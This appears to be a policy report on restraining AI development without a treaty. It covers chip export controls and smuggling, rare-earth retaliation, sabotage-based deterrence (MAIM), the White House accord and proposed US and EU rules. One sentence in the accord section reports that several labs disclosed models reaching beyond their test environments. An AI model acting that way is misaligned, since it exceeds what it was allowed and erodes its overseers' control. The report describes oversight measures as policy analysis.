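|---|---|---|
| Members | Eight experts, including Russian and Chinese nationals | Eleven governments, without Russia or China |
| Authority | Security Council mandate, with a call on all UN members to cooperate | Only what its members' own laws allow |
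| Evidence | Replies from governments, expert investigations and public sources | Members' intelligence and public sources |
| Use of findings | Regular UN reports, and names proposed for UN sanctions | Public reports, which members can use for their own sanctions |
| What could end it | One veto at an annual renewal | Its members' loss of interest |

The team can be more frank than a panel with a Russian expert. In its first report, in May 2025, it described the arms trade between North Korea and Russia and said that North Korea had sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024. A panel with a Russian expert would have struggled to agree on that text. But Russia and China reject the team's authority, and a government friendly with both can dismiss its findings as relabelled American intelligence.

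A similar group could publish satellite evidence about AI data centres if an official inspectorate closed. This would preserve some of the warning the inspectorate gave, but the group would have no right to enter buildings.

### Sanctions on Russia since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and more than 30 other governments restricted sales of chips and other goods with military uses. In June the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that global chip exports to Russia had fallen by about 90%. The fall didn't last, because traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates took over much of the business, often selling goods from companies based in the sanctioning countries. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia imported $8.8 billion of goods useful on the battlefield in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before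 the invasion.

That figure makes the controls look weaker than they were, because it measures money and Russia was paying more. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that the price of controlled goods exported from China to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, against 9% for the same kinds of goods sent elsewhere. If all the battlefield goods had become 87% dearer, spending 90% as much would have bought

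0.90 / 1.87 ≈ 0.48

of the earlier quantity. This is only a rough guide, since the two estimates cover different goods and years, and some Chinese sellers may have supplied better versions at the higher prices. Still, a coalition that left out China seems to have cost Russia something like half of what its money used to buy. Russia could afford it, and went on making missiles.

Chip controls are in one way better suited to restricting AI than missiles. A missile needs a few fairly ordinary chips, which dozens of firms make, whereas a leading AI developer needs tens of thousands of the most advanced chips working together, has very few suppliers, and must replace the chips every few years. Enough smuggled chips to keep a missile factory running would do little for such a developer. But smugglers profit much more from each AI chip, which is worth about $31,000 and fits in a suitcase.

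### What chip controls are meant to achieve

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that American chip controls are mainly an attempt to limit AI. If Chinese developers have less compute, they should reach dangerous capabilities later, and American developers could slow down for safety work without losing their lead.

This argument has become more prominent with the prospect of AI that improves itself. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes the view of the AI company Anthropic and its allies that the United States can accept limits on how fast its own developers move only if China slows down too. In Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, tighter controls give democracies a commanding lead, while looser ones leave China close behind. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competition, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

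The other purpose is bargaining power. If Beijing wants chips that only American companies and their partners can supply, Washington can offer access to them in return for limits or inspections. The two purposes conflict, because trading chips for concessions gives up some of the lead.

The United States designs most AI chips but doesn't control everything needed to make them. The last column below gives a rough judgement of what would happen if one partner stopped cooperating while the rest continued.

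| Choke point | Main firms or places | Effect of losing that partner |
|---|---|---|
| Making advanced processors | TSMC, Taiwan | Chinese designers could get much better chips within a year or so |
| Fast memory for AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | Huawei could complete more of its processors within months |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, Netherlands | Chinese factories could make denser chips, but only after several years |
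| Other chip-making tools and materials | Tokyo Electron and others, Japan | Chinese factories could fill gaps in their production lines gradually |
| Data centres and shipping routes | Malaysia, Singapore and others | Chinese companies could use Nvidia's chips almost at once |

Washington can apply its export controls to many of these firms without their governments' permission. Its foreign direct product rules claim control over goods made abroad with American technology, and TSMC, for example, cannot easily do without American tools. But American officials can't search a warehouse in Malaysia or read a Dutch company's service records without local help. Each use of the rules also gives foreign firms more reason to replace their American parts.

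The Netherlands and Japan added their own restrictions on chip-making equipment in 2023, after months of American pressure, but these did not completely match the American rules. In November 2026, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that American senators were still considering legislation to make the two countries match them.

### Four years of changing rules

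American policy has tightened overall since October 2022, but with several reversals.

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Stopped sales to China of the best AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Extended the ban to slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under the first limit |
| December 2024 | Restricted the fast memory that AI chips need |
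| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers |
| April 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20, another Nvidia chip designed to fit the limits |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July–August 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again, in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Announced that it would allow sales of the H200, in return for 25% |
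| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres |

The US government banned H20 sales to China in April, but by December it had agreed to allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's rated processing power. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying American chips because it wanted them to support Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

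The November 2026 rule closed a gap that had existed from the start. The earlier controls covered the shipment of chips, but a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in a data centre in another country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the new threshold. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre if they know it will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly

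12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Linked data centres count as one. Sites already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though many American-owned sites are exempt.

The rule's origin bears on how stable the policy is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, normally writes such rules itself. This time, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. The Treasury and Commerce had been fighting over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly accused Commerce of acting too slowly.

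Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Eleven days later the board took him back, having "received input from senior levels of the United States government" (Pensalwar, 2026, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*). The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist the same day.

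### How many chips reached China anyway?

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. According to the study, smuggling on this scale was significantly undermining the controls.

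*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a December 2026 report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much larger estimate. It calculates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through a third country counts as Taiwanese in China's figures but not as a sale to China in Taiwan's. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China.

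That mismatch alone proves little, since the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell. But servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged about $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. Using public data, Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Outsiders can't check the 1.5-gigawatt total because SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data to investors and companies, but a large leak is hard to dispute.

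Renting foreign computing power may have mattered more than smuggling chips. ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported in October 2026 that Chinese companies were using foreign cloud services equivalent to about a million H100s, and that this could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The November rule threatens most of that growth, but Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad. The United States could change that without any ally's cooperation.

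### How much compute does China have?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, used satellite images to examine one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted and measured the cooling equipment on each building to estimate how much power its computers could use. Four buildings, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, had enough cooling for AI chips, and three of them were operating. They then worked out which chips were probably inside from records of Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and installation.

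The result was about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. The range is wide because satellite images don't show the chips. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times the computing capacity of the central estimate and about eight times that of the upper end.

China's limited domestic chip production explains much of the gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's total, and that its newest chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Huawei's total output of computing power is therefore around 1/25 of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to stay roughly four years behind until 2030, largely because China cannot buy the best chip-printing machines and probably won't build its own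 until after then.

Huawei's newest chip has half the performance of an H100. If every chip Huawei made in 2026 matched it, the year's output would equal 750,000 H100s, fewer than the million that Chinese companies were already renting abroad. An estimate of China's AI computing power based only on Huawei's factories would miss both the rented chips and the smuggled ones, and one based only on data centres in China would miss those rented abroad.

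Rhodium Group tries to count all of it, and expects the United States to have about six times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027 if existing trends continue. Strict enforcement against smuggling and renting, and an end to H200 sales, would together double that to 12 times.

How much lead time would that doubling buy? Suppose, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, that better software cuts the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A developer with half the compute then has to wait *t* years for software to make up the difference, where

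3ᵗ = 2, so *t* ≈ 0.63 years,

or between seven and eight months. The calculation assumes that a country's largest training runs grow in line with its total compute, which may not be true. Faster software progress would shorten the delay. But eight months is about as long as the whole present lead. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives up to nine months.

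By the same formula, a sixfold advantage in compute should already give a lead of about 1.6 years. The actual lead is much shorter, presumably because Chinese developers learn from published research and American models and use their chips efficiently, none of which compute controls alone can stop.

The controls created only part of the compute gap between China and the United States, and Brookings also blames limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. China would have fewer AI chips than the United States even under free trade.

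### China's answer: rare earths

China has its own choke point in refining rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in the strong magnets inside electric cars, wind turbines and missiles, and in much of the equipment that makes chips. It had 91% of the world's rare earth refining capacity in 2024, according to S&P Global figures quoted in EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

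China has timed its export restrictions to answer American trade measures. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted exports of memory chips, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. In October 2025, ten days after Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms, China announced export controls on five more rare earths.

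The October rules also covered foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the United States has long used the same kind of control on semiconductors. A factory in Japan or the Netherlands could therefore have to follow both American rules about its customers and Chinese rules about its materials.

The retaliation worked, and within weeks Washington suspended the blacklist extension for a year and Beijing suspended its October rules for the same period. On 9 November 2026, China extended its suspension only until 10 January 2027. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China later extended the suspension of its separate ban on critical minerals by two months. The licence requirements for the first seven rare earths were never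 part of the truce and still apply.

Fear of another round also seems to have weakened American enforcement. When a reporter asked about the delay over Megaspeed, President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News. The threat has slowed the controls but not stopped them. The United States still issued its remote-access rule, and the truce was in place in early December.

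Rare-earth controls have the same weakness as chip controls. Every time China uses them, other countries have a stronger reason to open mines and refineries. Both governments' controls become less effective over the years, which could tempt either government to use them while they still work.

### Are chip controls less dependent on others than a treaty?

The case for controls is that they don't require China's signature, inspectors in China or an international court, and that one government can tighten them within days. Feith, testifying to Congress in favour of controls in June 2026, cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI compute as the United States that year, and no AI treaty has had a comparable effect.

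The controls depend on allies, and on officials and companies doing routine work in many countries. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, an advocacy paper, says the known profits from smuggling are far larger than the budget of the agency meant to prevent it. When companies take the rules seriously, they can act faster than inspectors. After the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for related data centres on hold. That response could fade if companies expect another reversal, which they have had good reason to do since 2025.

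Export controls are in one respect less stable than a treaty, because a government can relax its own controls without breaking a promise to anyone. If it broke a treaty, the other parties could protest. US controls last only as long as the White House, Congress and the chip industry accept them.

Jensen Huang and others make a different objection, that China will stop needing American chips sooner if it is denied them. Rhodium Group's scenarios make it possible to test this by showing how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030.

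| | China's chip industry grows slowly | China's chip industry grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in either column. Even in the worst case for Huang's opponents, where strict controls cause fast growth in China that looser ones would have prevented, the United States has the same fivefold lead. Much of China's push for self-reliance would also continue without the controls, because Beijing has chosen to limit its dependence on American chips even when it could buy them.

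But it also matters who supplies China's compute, not only how much it has. With looser controls, many of China's chips in 2030 would still be American or sit in foreign data centres, and the United States could cut off new supplies in a crisis. If controls are strict and its own chip production grows quickly, nearly all of China's chips would be Chinese, and the United States would have the same lead but much less bargaining power.

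That would also complicate a later agreement. The AI 2040 plan relies on manufacturers' customer records to find existing chips, but smuggling makes those records inaccurate. A Chinese government that declared its chips honestly would have to reveal how many had come in illegally, and might not know the number itself. American inspectors would have to visit new Chinese chip factories too. Beijing could also respond to the controls by breaking off the AI dialogue, as it broke off nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

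Controls can also make an agreement more likely, because a country short of chips has more to gain from one. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on this. The incentive works only if the target country believes that accepting limits on AI would end the restrictions. So far Washington has relaxed its controls in exchange for a share of Nvidia's revenue and access to rare earths, so Beijing has learned that it can get relief without limiting its AI.

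## Can the threat of sabotage restrain AI development without a treaty?

A government that can't keep chips from a rival could threaten to disable the data centres where the rival uses them. This requires no treaty, and it might make leaders more cautious about racing to superintelligence. But without any agreement, neither side would know exactly what would provoke an attack, which makes the threat more likely to lead to war.

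### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the best-known proposal for deterring AI development through the threat of sabotage, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that great powers would sabotage a rival's AI project if it came close to giving that rival dominance. A rival that controlled a superintelligence could overpower every other state, and one that lost control of it would endanger everyone. In their view, a government that expected sabotage would be less likely to seek dominance through AI.

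The possible responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest gives the rival a chance to back down.

Two other policies accompany the threat. Non-proliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. It relies partly on chip controls, and so on the allies who help enforce them. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces, so that it doesn't fall far behind.

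Supporters say that MAIM mostly describes what states would do anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that intelligence services already spy on foreign technology and that military hackers prepare attacks on it as part of their job. Leading AI projects are also exposed, because they need data centres that cost billions and are too large and hot to put underground easily. Barnett and Scher cite earlier sabotage of the German, Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes, but those countries had far less power to retaliate than China has.

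Hendrycks and his co-authors also want governments to strengthen this deterrence. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article setting out the proposal, expects MAIM to become the default but says the United States must make clear that dangerous projects will provoke retaliation. If governments have to spell out the threat, deterrence is not fully automatic. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks why, apart from export controls, states weren't already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects. Some sabotage might be covert, but a secret threat would deter very few of the world's AI developers.

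### Would a rival see the danger coming?

Chips, data centres and power supplies are the easiest parts of an AI project to watch, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that new algorithms and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter as much. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its developers needed much less computing infrastructure than their American competitors.

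States could misjudge a rival's progress in either direction. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary national cloud service, American analysts might conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. They might also miss a real breakthrough that needed few new chips.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real dashes to superintelligence were rare. Imagine 50 large AI projects, one of which is a real dash. If analysts have a 90% chance of spotting it and a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting each of the other 49, they will on average flag 0.9 real dashes and 2.45 harmless projects. The chance that any flagged project is dangerous is then

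0.9 / (0.9 + 2.45) ≈ 0.27.

The figures are invented, but they show why a government should want much more evidence than a single warning before it attacks.

### Would both sides recognise the same red line?

Hendrycks's main proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human help. MIRI objects that AI's usefulness to researchers grows smoothly, so a developer could approach full automation in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know less.

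Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested this threat by taking down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect because a government planning to black out a city knows its act is hostile, while a company that automates the last parts of its research may think it is making an ordinary business decision. Several leading companies openly plan to automate AI research.

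Governments could reduce the confusion by talking regularly about which projects alarm them. They could also draw the line earlier, as MIRI suggests, at something more visible, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. But that would mean threatening to attack much of today's AI industry, including projects that pose little danger.

### Could a government act in time and do lasting damage?

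Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. Estimates in Forethought's work on chip accumulation suggest that this time will shrink if compute keeps growing. If the escalation ladder has five steps and the attacker gives the rival a month to notice and respond to each, reaching the top takes five months. If the recursion took two months, a government would have to skip most of the steps that are supposed to prevent a war.

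Sabotage may also cause only a delay. Developers keep earlier versions of a model and can restart training from one. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China often slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage but never stopped them.

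Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM might not stop a determined government, but they argue that it would still make the race slower and more expensive, because the government would have to spend money protecting its projects. If the government kept hardening them and refused to negotiate, other states would also have clearer evidence of its intentions.

MAIM has been compared to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The example is not encouraging, because Iran's engineers kept their knowledge after the 2025 bombing and inspectors had less information about the programme. An attack on an AI project could likewise leave copies of its models intact and make the developer more secretive.

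It is also hard to judge how much delay would help. If sabotage cost American developers a year and Chinese developers kept working, China would more than make up its lag of about eight months, and Washington would see the attack as an attempt to win the race. So China would probably have to limit its own AI development too. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney thinks China might agree to such limits if it was worried enough to attack, and that the United States would find a mutual slowdown easier to accept.

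### Could sabotage stay short of war?

Fear of retaliation could stop a government from carrying out its threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a 2018 American policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If that warning protects the American power grid, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, it may also protect American data centres from Chinese sabotage.

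Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and misreads what it sees. Attacking only a few of the largest data centres would be easier but would do less to stop the other country's AI programme.

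Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that clearer warnings and more gradual responses would reduce them. They are right that frightened governments might attack without having heard of MAIM. But a government that has publicly committed to sabotage has an added reason to attack, because rivals may stop believing its threats if it holds back.

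On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was also damaged. According to a Georgia Tech analysis, this was the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. The attacks interrupted banking and payments (Kahn, 2026), which shows that even a limited attack on a data centre could disrupt ordinary people's lives. But Iran was already at war, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a government would start a war over AI.

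Delaney has put rough numbers on the whole argument, using China as the attacker:

- A 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence.
- A 60% chance that, in that case, China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks.
- A 60% chance that, if both of those held, the United States would back down to avoid a world war.

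Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 25% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) that MAIM works as described. They also imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. That outcome need not mean nuclear war, but it is about two-thirds as likely as success.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return, but the two are less alike than their names.

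| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | A missile launch is usually easy to recognise | Dangerous AI research can look like ordinary research |
| Speed | Missiles arrive within minutes, but enough weapons survive to answer later | A rival has to act before the project succeeds |
| Threat | To retaliate after an attack | To prevent a project from finishing |

The most important difference is that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, while MAIM relies on prevention. A country whose missile submarines can survive an attack can wait after an alarm, find out what happened and still strike back. Under MAIM, waiting could be fatal if the alarm is real. Mazarr therefore argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War superpowers avoided war because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

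Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including clear attribution of an attack and near-certain retaliation, and find that AI lacks or may lack each of them. Hendrycks and Khoja consider much of this irrelevant, because the prospect of sabotage might deter a developer even if nobody could prove who was responsible, and a preventive attack doesn't require the attacker to have survived an earlier one.

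The threat of sabotage can work without attribution, but attribution still matters after a suspected attack. If a data centre failed during a crisis, its owner might blame the wrong country. The main reassurance is that a mistaken cyberattack on a data centre would do far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch, but that also makes it easier for a leader to approve a cyberattack on weak evidence.

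### The agreement hidden inside the threat

The proposal needs a good deal of cooperation to be stable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare maintaining it to maintaining the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences so that the United States and the Soviet Union would each remain vulnerable to retaliation. The measures they discuss include understandings about dangerous projects, remote data centres, inspections and even a joint off-switch. The table gives a rough judgement of how much one government could do alone.

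| What MAIM needs | What one government can do alone | What needs the other's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red lines | Announce its own | A shared understanding of what crosses them |
| A crisis channel | Appoint people to answer calls | Someone at the other end, with authority to reply |
| Data centres away from cities | Move its own | Similar choices by its rival |
| A view of the rival's work | Spy | Inspections and truthful declarations |
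| Projects that remain vulnerable | Leave its own exposed | Assurance that its rival isn't protecting its own |

The planned US-China incident channel could help with accidents, but it doesn't settle which AI projects either government would consider intolerable. The most awkward requirement is that projects stay exposed to sabotage. A company needs good security to keep terrorists from stealing its models, but Barnett and Scher note that this security must also be weak enough for a foreign power to see what the company is doing and sabotage it.

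Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of an attack gives states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular. To make a convincing threat, a government must be able to recognise a violation, but it may need the inspections to do so. It could threaten unrelated targets until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be blackmail on a scale with little precedent.

Barnett and Scher doubt that the threat of sabotage would be stable, mainly because a government must be able to detect a dangerous project and disable it in less than the rival's breakout time. If detection takes three months and an effective response takes two, the threat can work against a breakout that takes a year but not against one that takes four months. Better monitoring would shorten detection, and dismantling data centres or chip factories would lengthen the breakout. Governments that did both would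 have built much of the off switch that Barnett and Scher prefer. They also worry that, without such measures, repeated sabotage would stop working as each side learned to block the methods already used against it.

They also raise an objection that better monitoring would not remove. Even if the United States and China trusted each other not to seek dominance, companies in both countries might still rush to build superintelligence for profit and lose control of it. A threat to sabotage bids for power might not cover a project that was merely careless.

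Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the minimal form of MAIM needs no new treaty but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They expect the danger of mutual sabotage to lead governments towards those arrangements. That could happen, much as fear of nuclear war helped to produce arms control. But if the arrangements later collapsed, governments would keep their sabotage plans and lose the inspections and agreed red lines. The strategy would then be in its least stable form when the two governments were already on bad terms.

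Nuclear deterrence survived the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, but this is only partly reassuring. It survived mainly because stopping a large missile attack remained very difficult, and protecting an AI project might be easier. The AI 2040 plan's mutually assured compute destruction would require each side to stay vulnerable, but under minimal MAIM either side could start protecting its data centres at any time.

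### Better hackers and more projects

AI is getting better at breaking into computers. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. Such models could make sabotage easier, but they could also find and repair weaknesses before an attacker used them. The government or company with the best AI would probably have the best defenses, so the project that rivals most wanted to stop could become the hardest to break into.

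*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which generally supports deterrence, warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left. A government would then have to choose between doing nothing and risking a war.

The strategy becomes even harder as the number of capable projects grows. Two rival states have only each other to watch, but if there are five, each must watch four others, which makes 20 relationships in which one state could misread another. Each country also has several developers. AI Frontiers counted at least a dozen American companies working on frontier models in 2025, some of them spread over several sites. If better methods let developers reach dangerous capabilities with fewer chips, sabotaging the largest data centres would no longer be enough. A weaker state could also have more reason to attack than a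 strong one. Delaney suggests that Russia might be more willing than China to use sabotage, because it has little hope of competing in AI.

Researchers at RAND recommend making AI systems and society harder to attack instead of relying on the threat of sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. Mazarr would also have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes.

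Mazarr would stabilise the race by hiding, dispersing and protecting data centres so that nobody could gain by attacking them, while Hendrycks and Khoja think a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic. They disagree mainly about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects a long and uneven process in which no single advance gives one country overwhelming power, so governments could safely wait. If an intelligence explosion could give one country such power within months, protecting data centres would make it harder for anyone to stop that country in time.

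## What can one government or one company do alone?

A government can regulate the AI developers on its own territory without a treaty or a threat of sabotage, and a company can hold back its own models without anyone's permission. How much either can achieve alone depends on how far ahead it is, because a developer that slows down may lose its lead. It also depends on whether courts will enforce government rules and company promises. The American government can do more alone than any other because most of the leading developers are American.

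### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's name for all AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should have:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
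- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three

The controls should also stop models from hacking into outside systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments, including four reported by Anthropic.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Each company has now agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for the controls by 31 December. Each has also agreed to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for auditing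 by signing a contract.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord does not depend on other countries, so a breakdown of international institutions would not affect it, but any company could abandon it without penalty.

The White House has also kept its voluntary testing framework from August confidential. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI and its allies, urged Trump to publish it. Until he does, outsiders can't tell what a company must do to pass a review or whether it has failed one.

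### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
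| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

All three would bind American developers if they became law, and none needs another country's help. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its regulator could require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, and so could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable when their models caused unintended harm to other people.

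Passing any of them will be difficult. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January, but a bill would still need the signature of a president who prefers to let companies police themselves, or enough votes to override his veto. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill that would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The revised version, like the other two proposals, would leave stronger state laws in force, such as the one California has had since 2025.

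Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take effect only 18 months after it was signed, which would be July 2028 even if Trump signed it on 1 January 2027. Until then, the main federal protection would be emergency orders to halt dangerous work, which the Commerce Secretary could issue almost immediately.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, a binding EU law, requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Act did not let the European Commission fine developers until a year later.

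In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The delay would matter little for the risk of losing control of AI, because those rules cover how organisations use AI, not how developers train frontier models.

A larger weakness, which the Act shares with other market rules, is that it mainly covers models offered to Europeans, not those a company uses only in its own laboratory. The EU can enforce the Act without a treaty, but only if American companies want European customers and the EU withstands American pressure. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

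### Would slowing alone give away the lead?

The main objection to strict domestic limits is that a country that slows its own developers will lose its lead to one that doesn't. Most recent estimates put American developers up to about eight or nine months ahead of their Chinese rivals.

Suppose the leading country is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *r* of its former pace, while its rival continues as before. The lead shrinks by (1 − *r*) months every month, so the rival draws level after *L*/(1 − *r*) months. Over that period the leader has delayed its own progress by

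(1 − *r*) × *L*/(1 − *r*) = *L* months.

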